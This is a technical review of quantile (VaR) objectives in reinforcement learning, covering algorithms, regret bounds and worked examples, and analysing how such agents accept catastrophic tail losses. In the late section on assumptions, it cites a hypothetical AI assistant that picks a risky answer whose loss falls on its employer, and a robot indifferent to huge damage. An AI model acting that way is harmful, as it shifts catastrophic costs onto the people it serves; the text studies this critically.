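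$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[R^{\pi}\mid \text{model}]\big).$$

The random quantity here is the model, not the outcome of a run. Li and colleagues distinguish this model uncertainty from the inherent uncertainty of the process. The two are easy to confuse, and Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues list the 2010 paper among studies of processes with known dynamics.

The quantile of the mean return and the quantile of the return can lead to different decisions, although they agree in this example. Suppose the haulier believes that the probability of ice on the mountain road is 0.1 with probability 0.8 and 0.3 with probability 0.2. The mean return on the mountain road is 54.5 in the first case and 33.5 in the second. At α = 0.20, the haulier may disregard the icier model, so the quantile of the means is 54.5 and the truck takes the mountain road. The quantile of the return leads to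 the same choice. The overall probability of ice is 0.14, which is below α, so the VaR is 50 on the mountain road and 40 on the motorway.

If the accident costs 1,000 instead of 100, the quantile of the return is still 50, and a haulier who maximises it keeps to the mountain road. But the mean under the less icy model drops to 18.5, so a haulier who maximises the quantile over models switches to the motorway. The second haulier averages over all the outcomes within each model, including the worst accidents, and disregards only the most unfavourable models.

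## How can an agent learn a quantile-optimal policy from experience?

The exact methods of the previous section need the transition probabilities. An agent that doesn't know them has to run the process many times and adjust its policy based on the returns. A single run can make its estimate of a quantile jump, whereas an estimate of the mean would change only slightly. The agent also has to keep track of a target or a level while still learning what its value should be.

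### Searching for the target during learning

Q-learning is a standard method for maximizing the mean return. It stores an estimate of this return for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken a little towards the reward received plus the best estimate in the next state. It doesn't require transition probabilities, so it is model-free.

In 2016 Gilbert and Weng adapted Q-learning to quantiles by combining it with the target-probability problem. The target is a rank θ in a list of end states ordered from worst to best, and a run earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the target and 0 otherwise. While Q-learning runs, the agent raises θ slightly if the estimated probability of success is at least 1 − α, and lowers θ otherwise. The steps in θ shrink faster than the steps in Q-learning, so the target hardly moves while the Q-values adapt to it.

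If θ lies between i and i + 1, ending at rank i gives a reward of i + 1 − θ, which falls gradually as θ rises. On the coin tree, the payoffs −100, 10, 12 and 20 have ranks 1 to 4. For θ between 3 and 4, gambling has an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.425 × (4 − θ), which equals 0.9 at θ = 3.06. At α = 0.10, the target therefore settles just above rank 3, whose payoff of 12 is the best VaR.

Gilbert and Weng tested the method on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*. A contestant answers up to 15 questions for rising prizes, has three lifelines, and can leave with the money at any point. After a wrong answer, the contestant keeps only the winnings secured at questions 5 and 10. With α = 0.3, the estimated probability of success approached 0.7 and the target approached rank 4 over 10 million learning steps. The contestant's actual success rate stayed slightly lower because the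 algorithm sometimes tried random actions. Gilbert and Weng didn't report average winnings or how badly the worst 30% of games ended. They also didn't prove that the method converges. The search has to be repeated for each new α.

### Learning a value for every level

Hau and colleagues proposed an algorithm in 2024 that learns the best VaR for all levels together. They call it VaR-Q-learning and describe it as the first model-free method that provably optimises VaR. If $q_t(s,\alpha,a)$ is the best VaR at level α with t steps left, starting with action a in state s, then

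$$q_{t+1}(s,\alpha,a)=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}q_t(s',u,a')\big],$$

where the next state s′ is random and u is a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This resembles the nested objective, which also applies VaR at every step, but a nested objective uses the same α in the next state instead of a random level.

The random level works because evaluating a quantile function at a uniformly random level reproduces the whole distribution. On the coin tree, the best value in G is 10 for u below 0.15 and 12 otherwise, while B is worth 20 at every level. The bracket is therefore 10 with probability 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, 12 with probability 0.425 and 20 with probability 0.5. Its VaR at α = 0.10 is 12, which is the correct answer. The calculation skips the step that needed transition probabilities, dividing the allowance among the next states.

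This combined distribution takes the best available value separately at each level, so no single policy produces it. Its lowest outcome is 10, but the policy that achieves a VaR of 12 loses 100 with probability 0.075. An engineer who reads the learned values at low levels as the losses this policy risks would miss the largest loss. Finding that loss requires evaluating the chosen policy separately.

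To act, the agent subtracts the reward it just received from the value it was aiming for, divides by γ, and finds the lowest level at which the next state can provide the result. On the coin tree, the agent still needs 12 after tails. The lowest level that gives 12 in G is 0.15, so it gambles.

For learning, Hau and colleagues store values on a grid of J evenly spaced levels. Each observed transition produces J possible targets, one for each level in the next state,

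$$y_j=r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',j/J,a').$$

In its simplest form, the update with step size η is

$$q(s,\alpha,a)\leftarrow q(s,\alpha,a)+\frac{\eta}{J}\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}\big(\alpha-\mathbf{1}\{y_j<q(s,\alpha,a)\}\big),$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 if the target is below the current estimate and 0 if it isn't. On average, the estimate moves down the slope of the quantile-regression loss. At the start of the coin tree, an estimate of 11 rises at a rate of 0.10 − 0.075 = 0.025, and an estimate of 15 falls at a rate of 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Both end up at 12.

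### Bounds for discrete returns

When returns are discrete, many estimates can minimise the quantile-regression loss, as on the mountain road at α = 0.10. Hau and colleagues deal with this by learning estimates at two neighbouring grid levels. Any estimate for a level at or below α is a lower bound on the VaR at α, and any estimate for a level strictly above α is an upper bound.

With 16 levels, α = 0.09 lies between 0.0625 and 0.125, where the mountain road's quantiles are 0 and 50. With 256 levels, the nearest levels on either side are about 0.090 and 0.094. The quantile is 0 at both, so the bounds meet. At exactly α = 0.10, the bounds never meet, however fine the grid, because the quantile jumps there.

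If the agent computes the lower values exactly and follows them, its policy's true VaR is at least as high as the value it calculated. The upper values don't provide this guarantee. In tests with 16, 256 and 4,096 levels, a policy based on them sometimes did worse than the lower bound.

To prove convergence, Hau and colleagues also replace the loss with a slightly curved version that has a single minimum, because the updates can keep moving among estimates that fit equally well under the original loss. They prove that the values then converge with probability 1 if the agent keeps updating every combination of time, state, level and action and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The limit is the solution for the curved loss, which only approximates the quantile, and the theorem does not include an estimate of how many samples the agent needs.

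### Results on seven small problems

Hau and colleagues compared policies on seven small test problems, with a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 steps. The table gives the 25% quantile of the return over 10,000 simulated runs. The distributional method adapts the work of Dabney and colleagues. The CVaR method uses the decomposition by Chow, Tamar and colleagues, which Hau and colleagues showed to be wrong in 2023.

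| Problem | Static VaR | Mean | Distributional VaR | Nested VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walk | −9.11 | −9.72 | −9.20 | −86.10 | −9.72 |
| Inventory 1 | 237.05 | 234.60 | 234.75 | 202.49 | 232.31 |
| Inventory 2 | 968.31 | 957.45 | 953.00 | 953.00 | 956.57 |
| Machine replacement | −2.84 | −2.95 | −18.21 | −20.00 | −4.12 |
| Population | −14,348.60 | −15,077.83 | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 |
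| River swim | 50.0 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 3.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.14 |

The static VaR method is best or joint best on every problem. Its advantage over maximising the mean is about 1% on the two inventory problems but about 50% on river swim and gambler's ruin. On machine replacement, the distributional method has a much lower 25% quantile than the policy that ignores risk, so choosing actions by a quantile without updating the level correctly can be worse than not using a quantile.

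The comparison omits mean returns and losses within the worst quarter of runs, so it can't show whether the policies with higher quantiles did worse on either. Hau and colleagues computed the winning policies from known transition probabilities on a grid of 4,096 levels, rather than learning them from experience. They tested learning separately with 256 levels. The learned values approached the computed ones as the number of samples grew, and the learned policy performed about as well as the computed one.

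### The gradient of a quantile

A table of values is impractical when a process has too many states to list. Instead, the agent usually uses a policy with adjustable parameters φ, such as the weights of a neural network, and changes φ in the direction that improves its objective. For a quantile objective, this requires the gradient of the quantile with respect to φ.

Suppose that the return has a continuous distribution function $F_\varphi$ with density $f_\varphi$. By definition, the quantile q satisfies $F_\varphi(q)=\alpha$ for every φ. Differentiating both sides, and remembering that q also depends on φ, gives

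$$\nabla_\varphi F_\varphi(q)+f_\varphi(q)\,\nabla_\varphi q=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_\varphi q=-\frac{\nabla_\varphi F_\varphi(q)}{f_\varphi(q)} .$$

The derivative in the numerator treats q as fixed. To raise the quantile, the agent has to lower the probability of ending at or below the quantile's current value. The density determines how far the quantile moves in response.

The agent can estimate this from N runs. For each run it computes $g_i=\sum_t\nabla_\varphi\log\pi_\varphi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$, the direction that makes the actions of run i more likely. With $\hat q$ as the sample quantile and $\hat f$ as an estimate of the density there,

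$$\nabla_\varphi q\approx-\frac{1}{N\hat f}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{R_i\le\hat q\}\,g_i .$$

The size of a shortfall does not affect a run's weight in the gradient. If $\hat q$ is 10, the agent makes the actions in a run that returns 9 and a run that loses 1,000,000 less likely to the same degree. Suppose a policy change makes returns just below 10 less common by 2 percentage points and huge losses more common by 1 point. The probability of ending below 10 then falls by 1 point, so the gradient points toward the change.

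The corresponding estimate for CVaR, as Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give it, is

$$\nabla_\varphi\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{R_i\le\hat q\}\,(R_i-\hat q)\,g_i .$$

Here the near miss has a weight proportional to 1 and the disaster has a weight proportional to 1,000,010.

For a policy gradient aimed at VaR, Luo and Delage cite *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper by Jiang, Peng and Hu, and point out that only the worst α share of runs contributes to such a gradient. Subtracting α from the indicator makes the other runs contribute too, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the terms $g_i$ average to zero over all runs. The agent then makes the actions of a run above the quantile slightly more likely, with weight α, and those of a run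 below it less likely, with weight 1 − α. But the weights still don't depend on how far the run ended from the quantile.

Discrete returns cause a more serious problem because they have no density. Suppose the haulier takes the mountain road with probability p and adjusts p by gradient steps. At α = 0.05, the VaR is 40 for p up to 0.5 and 0 for any higher p. If the haulier starts at p = 0.8, the gradient is zero, so p stays at 0.8 even though switching to the motorway would raise the VaR to 40. CVaR at the same level is −80p for p above 0.5, so gradient steps on CVaR would lower p and move the haulier towards the motorway.

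### Using quantiles to speed up CVaR training

The CVaR gradient also uses little of the data. With α = 0.1 and 20 runs per update, the agent learns from two runs and discards 18, including all the successful ones. If the worst runs all have the same return, their shortfall below $\hat q$ is zero, so the gradient is zero too.

Luo and Delage use quantiles to get round this. CVaR is the average of the quantiles at all levels from 0 to α, so they maximise

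$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)+\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(R)\big],$$

where β is uniform between 0 and α. Both terms equal CVaR, so ω doesn't change the objective. It only determines how much of the learning signal comes from each way of estimating CVaR.

Luo and Delage adapt the recursion by Hau and colleagues for the quantile term. The agent draws a starting level between 0 and α for each run and works out how the level should change as rewards arrive. It then favours actions that make the next target less likely to fall below the current quantile estimate. It learns the quantile estimates from all runs. The trained policy depends only on the ordinary state, so it may perform worse than the best history-dependent policy. Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile part converges by itself, but ω can decay to zero during training, so that the method ends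 as ordinary CVaR optimisation.

They tested the method on three tasks with an obvious safe option, repeating the training ten times with different random seeds:

- In a maze, each step costs 1 and the goal pays 10. The shortest path crosses a square whose reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 30. At α = 0.1 the safe choice is a longer path around it. The plain CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the new method quickly settled on the long path with a high mean return. Return Capping, a rival method, also reached a high mean return but didn't always learn the long path.
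- In a moon-landing simulation, landing on the right half of the ground adds a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. At α = 0.2, only the new method came close to always landing on the left. It had the highest CVaR and a slightly higher mean return than Return Capping.
- In a balancing task, the reward becomes noisy once a cart moves too far to one side. The new method combined a high mean return with a high CVaR. The plain CVaR gradient also avoided the noisy region but learned more slowly.

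In these experiments, Luo and Delage report CVaR at level 0.2, a measure of tail losses, for the second and third tasks. For the maze, they report the mean return and how often the agent took the long path. The objective throughout was CVaR, so the results are evidence that quantile estimates make CVaR training more efficient, not that maximising one quantile limits losses. They averaged over levels because a single VaR does not account for outcomes beyond it and may not penalise catastrophes enough.

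### Optimistic exploration

None of these methods comes with an estimate of how much the agent loses while it learns. The usual measure is regret, which for a quantile objective is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Big(\max_\pi\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R^{\pi})-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R^{\pi_k})\Big),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode k. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode tends to zero. (The two papers that follow use the lower quantile.)

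*Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) bounds this regret for an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes. The agent keeps a set of models, centered on its estimates, that are consistent with the data. Before each episode it looks for the policy, and the model from this set, that together give the highest quantile, then follows that policy. The agent does well if the optimistic model is right, and otherwise the episode provides data that help to rule it out.

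With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with high probability the regret is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{2}{\kappa}\right)^{H+1}H\sqrt{SATH},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The constant κ is the smallest jump in any of the distributions that the calculation uses at any step. A rare outcome therefore makes κ small. On the mountain road, κ is at most 0.04 because of the accident.

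The bound grows with the square root of T, as in the best results for the mean, but its first factor makes it nearly useless for long episodes. With κ = 0.1 and ten steps, this factor is about 10^13, even in the slightly tighter form in the paper's theorem. The bound then falls below H × T, the maximum possible regret, only after more than 10^26 episodes. Actual regret may be much lower, but the paper has no experiments to test this or to measure mean returns or tail losses.

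The agent also considers only models whose margin is at least κ, but in practice it wouldn't know κ. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues suggest starting with a guess and reducing it if regret seems to grow in proportion to T. This is hard to apply because an agent can't observe its regret without knowing the best achievable quantile.

### Averaging the quantiles just below the level

In August 2026, Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues published a second algorithm whose bound no longer grows exponentially with the horizon. The agent plans with a lower-buffered quantile, which is the average of the quantiles in a band of width β just below α:

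$$Q_\alpha^{\beta}(R)=\frac{1}{\beta}\int_{\alpha-\beta}^{\alpha}Q_u(R)\,du,\qquad 0<\beta\le\alpha .$$

Unlike a single quantile, this average changes gradually when the probabilities change slightly. At β = α the band covers the whole tail, and the buffered quantile is CVaR. With a smaller β, the agent still ignores the worst α − β of outcomes. For the mountain road at α = 0.05:

| Buffer β | Levels in the band | Buffered quantile | If the accident returns −1,000 |
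|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 to 0.05 | −50 | −500 |
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 | −80 | −800 |

With β = 0.02, the agent takes the accident into account only because its probability, 0.04, is above 0.03. At 0.03 or less, the accident would lie entirely below the band.

The buffered quantile equals the exact quantile if the band is narrow enough. To measure how narrow, Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues use the plateau constant

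$$\rho=\min_\pi\big[\alpha-P(R^{\pi}<Q_\alpha(R^{\pi}))\big],$$

which is the distance below α over which every policy's quantile stays constant. On the mountain road it is 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, and on the motorway it is 0.05, so ρ = 0.01. For any β up to ρ, the buffer makes no difference to the value of any policy. It also gives no protection, because the agent is back to maximising a plain quantile.

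Their algorithm narrows the band over time, with β = α/log(e + k) after k episodes. It therefore begins with CVaR and gradually removes the protection that CVaR provides. The upper bound on regret, again without logarithmic factors, is of order

$$H\,e^{\alpha/\rho}+\frac{H^2}{\alpha}\sqrt{SAT}.$$

The first term covers the period before β falls to ρ. For the two roads, α/ρ is 5 and this period lasts 146 episodes. If the accident had probability 0.049, α/ρ would be 50 and the period would last about 5 × 10^21 episodes. The second bound therefore replaces exponential growth in the horizon with exponential growth in α/ρ.

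Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues also claim a lower bound. For any algorithm and any T above a constant times A/ρ², they construct a process in which the expected regret is at least of order $(H/\rho)\sqrt{AT}$. The first action leads to a return of either H − 1 or 0, and the probability of 0 is α − ρ for one action and α + ρ for all the others. With α = 0.10, ρ = 0.01 and 11 steps, the best action returns 10 with probability 0.91 and the others return 10 with probability 0.89. The mean returns are 9.1 and 8.9, but the α-quantiles are 10 and 0. Choosing a wrong action therefore gives the largest possible quantile regret but lowers the mean return by only 0.2.

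The argument holds for T near A/ρ², since distinguishing the actions takes on the order of 1/ρ² trials of each. It can't hold for much larger T. Finding the best action here is a standard bandit problem, and well-known algorithms choose wrongly only about (A log T)/ρ² times, so their regret grows with log T, far more slowly than the claimed $\sqrt{T}$.

### A test on selling an asset

The exact buffered algorithm has to store every return distribution the agent could achieve from each state, which soon becomes impossible. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues therefore used a simplified planner in their experiment. It considers only six candidate models and keeps one plan for each state and period. In each state, it chooses the action with the highest buffered quantile at the original level α. This makes it a consistent planner, as described in the earlier section on changing levels, rather than an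 agent whose level changes.

In the test, a seller has ten periods to sell an asset. The first offer is always 5. If the seller refuses, the next offer is drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 0 to 24. The return is the accepted offer divided by 24. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes with each of three random seeds and compared the results with those of six other algorithms, none of which accounts for α.

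For α = 0.10, they report only mean returns. The quantile agent fell short of the best possible mean by a total of 229 over the 2,000 episodes, or nearly 3 points per sale on the offer scale. UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm for the mean, lost 16, and the best of the remaining algorithms lost 586. For the median and the 90% quantile, they report the shortfall from an approximate best quantile, which was 1.15 and 0.79 for the quantile agent and 9.13 and 2.79 for UCBVI. They do not report losses below the quantile, and the lowest possible return in this task is zero.

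The problem is small enough to solve exactly. A seller who refuses the first offer gets nine more. One who holds out for 19 or more fails to get it with probability (19/25)^9 = 0.085, so the best 10% quantile is 19. Calculating the other policies with the true probabilities, and leaving out the buffer, gives these results on the offer scale:

| Policy | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
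| Best for that quantile | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| The simplified planner's rule | 13 | 22 | 24 |
| Maximise the mean | 17 | 22 | 24 |

The second row matches the policies the agent learned, under which it would accept first-period offers of at least 14, 22 and 24 for the three levels. At α = 0.10, a seller who maximises the mean therefore does better than the quantile agent both on average and at the 10% quantile. The quantile agent accepts offers it should refuse because it applies the 10% level again in every period.

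The median figures are also less impressive than they look. A policy with a median of 22 falls 1/24 short of the best in each episode, which adds up to about 83 over 2,000 episodes. Gaps of 1.15 and 9.13 are possible only if the approximate best value was too low. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues do warn that this value is a numerical benchmark rather than the exact optimum.

### Learning under a quantile constraint

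An agent can also learn to maximise the mean while keeping a quantile above a floor b. This limits only the probability of falling below the floor, which must not exceed α. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues list Lagrangian methods among the usual approaches to such constraints, and cite *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* by Chow, Ghavamzadeh, Janson and Pavone, a paper from 2015 that appeared in a journal in 2018. The general idea is to charge the agent a penalty λ for every run that ends below the floor and to maximise

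$$\mathbb{E}\big[R-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{R<b\}\big]+\lambda\alpha .$$

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary problem of maximising a mean, with the accumulated reward included in the state. The agent raises λ when more than a fraction α of recent runs ended below the floor, and lowers it when fewer did.

Suppose the haulier wants a return of at least 40 in 95% of trips. The mountain road returns less than 40 with probability 0.10 and has a mean return of 54.5, so with the penalty it is worth 54.5 − 0.10λ, compared with 40 for the motorway. The two are equal at λ = 145. The haulier takes the mountain road when λ is below 145, which makes λ rise, and the motorway when λ is above 145, which makes it fall. If λ moves in small steps, the trips end up divided about equally between the roads. About 5% of all trips then return less than 40, and the mean return is about 47.25.

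Choosing a road at random can therefore help under a constraint, although it can never raise the best VaR when VaR is the objective. But an algorithm that returns only its final policy may return one that always takes the same road, and always taking the mountain road violates the constraint.

The penalty is the same for a return of 39 and a loss of 1,000,000, so the constraint ignores the size of losses just as the quantile objective does. The mean still depends on that size, so the haulier would stay on the motorway if the accident cost 1,000. This safeguard disappears if the constraint applies to a separate cost that isn't part of the reward. A delivery robot might maximise the number of parcels it delivers while keeping damage below 100 euros on 95% of days. On the remaining 5% of days, neither the objective nor the constraint gives it any reason to prefer 200 euros of damage to 2 million.

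## Will a quantile-optimising agent accept catastrophic losses in the tail it ignores?

A quantile-optimising agent will accept catastrophic losses in the tail if doing so raises the quantile. An agent that maximises VaR at level α will take on a loss of any size if this makes its other runs slightly better and the probability of ending below the quantile stays at or below α. If the losses leave the quantile unchanged, the agent is indifferent to them, and whether it accepts them depends on details such as how its algorithm breaks ties.

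### Indifference and incentive

Two policies that differ only below the quantile have the same VaR, so the agent is indifferent between them. The haulier, for example, was indifferent to free safety barriers on the mountain road, but had an incentive to go without them once they cost 1 per trip. An indifferent agent may avoid the loss by luck, but an agent with an incentive accepts it every time, and a better optimiser finds more ways to gain by accepting such losses.

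*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two robot controllers. The first has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3, VaR ignores the worst outcome of each, so it is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second. A robot that minimises VaR therefore strictly prefers the second controller, accepting a 20% chance of losing 10 billion to reduce its VaR by 0.01.

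In a sequence of decisions, the agent also has to consider what else it could do with its allowance for bad outcomes. Suppose its current level is a, and it can choose between a sure payoff and a gamble. The gamble pays g more than the sure payoff, except that with probability ε it causes a loss too large to make up later. Let v(a) be the best VaR of the remaining steps at level a. If the agent gambles and survives, its level drops to (a − ε)/(1 − ε), so gambling is strictly better when

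$$\varepsilon\le a\quad\text{and}\quad g>v(a)-v\!\left(\frac{a-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right).$$

The right-hand side of the second condition is what the agent could have gained later with the allowance it uses up now. If the agent has no later use for the allowance, the right-hand side is zero and any positive g satisfies the condition. The size of the loss doesn't appear in either condition.

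The gain also has to improve the outcomes that determine the quantile. On the coin tree, the best plan at α = 0.10 has a VaR of 12, which comes from the payoff in G, while B pays 20. Risking a huge loss in B for a payoff of 22 would not raise this VaR, so the agent would have no incentive to do it.

### Ten chances to gamble

At each of ten steps, an agent with α = 0.05 can take a certain payoff of 1 or a gamble that pays 2 with probability 0.99 and loses L with probability 0.01. Let L be 1,000,000. Any other large number would give the same plan.

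If the agent decides in advance to gamble n times, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Without a catastrophe, its return is 10 + n.

| Gambles n | P(catastrophe) | VaR, α = 0.05 | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.0394 | 14 | −39,986 |
| 5 | 0.0490 | 15 | −49,985 |
| 6 | 0.0585 | about −1,000,000 | −59,984 |
| 10 | 0.0956 | about −1,000,000 | −99,980 |

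The best plan gambles five times. Compared with never gambling, it raises VaR by 5 and lowers the mean by about 50,000. A plan that reacts to events can't do better, because the agent learns only whether a catastrophe has happened so far.

It doesn't matter which five steps the agent chooses. If it gambles at the start, its level changes as follows:

| Gambles survived | Level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 |
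| 1 | 0.0404 |
| 2 | 0.0307 |
| 3 | 0.0209 |
| 4 | 0.0110 |
| 5 | 0.0010 |

Each gamble subtracts 0.01 from the allowance, and dividing the rest by 0.99 gives the level for the runs that survive. This is the level-allocation recursion from the section on known environments, with a level of 1 for the runs that end in catastrophe. After five gambles the level is below 0.01, so the agent takes the sure payoff in the remaining five steps and would seem very cautious to someone who watched only those steps.

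The gambles don't have to be identical. If they are independent and each has its own gain $g_i$ and loss probability $\varepsilon_i$, the agent chooses the set with the highest total gain for which

$$\prod_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

This is a knapsack problem, in which the agent fills a limited capacity with the most valuable items. The capacity here is the tail probability that the objective ignores, and a gamble that could lose a billion uses up no more of it than one that is equally likely to lose a thousand.

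### What the agent does after a catastrophe

Once a gamble has failed, the run stays below the quantile whatever the agent does. The quantile level is then 1, where Hau and colleagues define VaR as infinite by convention. Every later action is therefore equally good under the objective, and so would be an action that lost a million for certain. If the first gamble fails, the agent may take the sure payoff nine times or gamble nine times, and gambling carries an 8.6% chance of losing another million.

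Indifference to tail losses can become an incentive to incur them when the losses are a separate cost and the quantile is a constraint on that cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that such a constraint is equivalent to a chance constraint, which limits the probability of excess cost. In an example from *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023), a huge cost arises at one step with probability δ, whatever the agent does, and otherwise that step has no cost. At the next step, the agent can earn a reward at a cost equal to its whole budget. The constraint allows the total cost to exceed the budget with probability δ.

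The optimal policy always takes the reward. If the first cost was zero, the total exactly equals the budget. If it was huge, the run has already exceeded the budget and further costs make no difference to the constraint. Since the agent maximises its mean reward, and the rewards in failed runs count towards that mean, it is strictly better off adding to the damage. (The example is not evidence that agents cause the first loss, which here is pure bad luck.)

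Ending an episode at the first failure prevents later losses but not the first. McMahan and Zhu discuss earlier methods that stop an episode once the agent exceeds its budget. They object that the agent keeps the reward it collected before then, so it still has a reason to choose unsafe actions.

### Other agents offered the same gambles

With a nested objective at α = 0.05, the agent takes the gamble every time, because the loss has probability 0.01 and the objective ignores the worst 5% of outcomes at each step. The probability of a catastrophe is 9.6% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. For ten steps, the nested value is 20, but the true 5% quantile of the return is −999,982. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying a risk measure at every step for consistency, with measures such as CVaR in mind, which account for the size of a loss. Applying VaR at every step also gives consistency,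 but the agent then ignores the same small risk each time.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) warns against accepting a tiny risk of ruin because it is a "one-off". If the risk is reasonable today, the same argument makes another one reasonable tomorrow, and with enough repetitions ruin becomes almost certain. With a probability of 1 in 10,000 each time, ruin is more likely than not after about 6,900 exposures.

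An agent that re-plans at a fixed 5% also gets a new allowance at every step. With more than five steps left, its plan always includes five gambles, and the VaR is the same whether it takes them now or later. If it breaks the tie by gambling early, it gambles at every step, because each new plan again puts a gamble first. If it breaks the tie by waiting, it takes the sure payoff until five steps remain and then gambles in all of them. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. It is 4.9% if the agent waits, but if the agent gambles early it is 9.6% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred.

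A single gamble has a mean of 1.98 − 0.01L, so an agent that maximises the mean accepts it only if L is at most 98. An agent that maximises CVaR at the 5% level refuses it once L exceeds 3.

| Agent | Gambles in 10 steps | P(catastrophe), 10 steps | P(catastrophe), 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static VaR, α = 0.05 | 5 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Re-planning VaR, α = 0.05 | 5 to 10 | 4.9% to 9.6% | 4.9% to 63% |
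| Nested VaR, α = 0.05 | 10 | 9.6% | 63% |
| Mean, L = 50 | 10 | 9.6% | 63% |
| Mean, L = 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The static quantile agent is more cautious than the mean-maximising agent when L is 50 and far less cautious when L is a million. It also keeps the probability of ending below its quantile at or below 5% however long the run is, which neither the nested agent nor the re-planning agent can guarantee.

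But this limit applies to one run. Twenty runs of ten steps contain a hundred gambles, with the same 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. The agent's total risk therefore depends on the choice of where one run ends and the next begins.

### How much does the example depend on its assumptions?

A limit on losses, such as the fixed range that Hau and colleagues assume for every reward, helps only if it is low enough, because a quantile agent can treat the worst loss in the range as if it didn't matter. The problem hardly exists for the agent that sells an asset, because its worst return is zero, but it can be serious for an agent whose worst return is −10 billion.

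Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions with obstacles, but not for costs that vary in size. If all collisions are equally bad, ignoring their severity does no harm. But an agent that maximises a quantile still has an incentive to accept a collision risk of up to 5% to gain a little time.

A limit on the agent's losses may also be no limit for anyone else. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that maximise the mean but have to stop when their budget runs out, so that they never count a loss beyond the budget. In one of their examples, an AI assistant with one answer left has 10 points of user satisfaction and three options:

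| Answer | Outcomes | True mean | Mean with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 10 with probability 0.9, −20 with 0.1 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme | 10 with probability 0.95, −100 with 0.05 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant chooses the extreme answer, and if things go wrong, its employer bears the remaining 90 points of the loss. Raising the penalty from 100 to 10,000 wouldn't change the assistant's choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that penalising a bad outcome is ineffective here, and that the designer has to reward alternatives that can't lead to it. The cap makes this agent as insensitive to the size of the loss as a quantile agent, although its objective isn't a quantile. A quantile agent at α = 0.06 would also choose the extreme answer. In the ten-step example, raising the sure payoff above 2 stops the gambling, but multiplying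 L by a thousand has no effect.

A better reply is that some tasks offer no action that exchanges a rare large loss for a frequent small gain. However, such actions are common wherever precautions take time or money. Skipping an inspection or going without insurance saves a little in nearly every run and occasionally leads to a large loss.

An agent can also build such a gamble from individually harmless actions. Suppose it can only bet on fair coin tosses. It bets 1, doubles the bet after each loss, and stops after the first win or after five losses. It gains 1 with probability 31/32 and loses 31 with probability 1/32 (about 0.031). At α = 0.05 the VaR is 1, compared with 0 for not betting, even though each bet is fair. Starting with a bet of 1,000 raises the VaR to 1,000 and the possible loss to 31,000. Checking the available actions one by one is therefore not enough to rule out dangerous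 gambles.

The agent may also not know about the rare loss, since a hundred trials of the ten-step gamble have a 37% chance of showing no catastrophe. *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* (2025) notes that estimates of extreme risk usually have large errors because there are so few observations of rare losses. But an agent that maximises the mean would make the same mistake if it had never seen the loss. The two agents behave differently once the loss appears in the data. If 300 trials contain three losses of a million, the mean-maximising agent stops gambling, while the quantile agent only goes from ten gambles to five.

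Defenders of quantile objectives can argue that ignoring the tail is an advantage. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) reports Rostek's view that quantile maximisation appeals to practitioners because errors in modelling the tail do not affect it. This is true of errors about the size of a loss, but not of errors about its probability. The ten-step agent gambles five times whether it believes that L is a thousand or a billion, but if the true probability of a loss on each gamble is 0.03 instead of the 0.01 it assumes, those five gambles carry a 14% chance of catastrophe.

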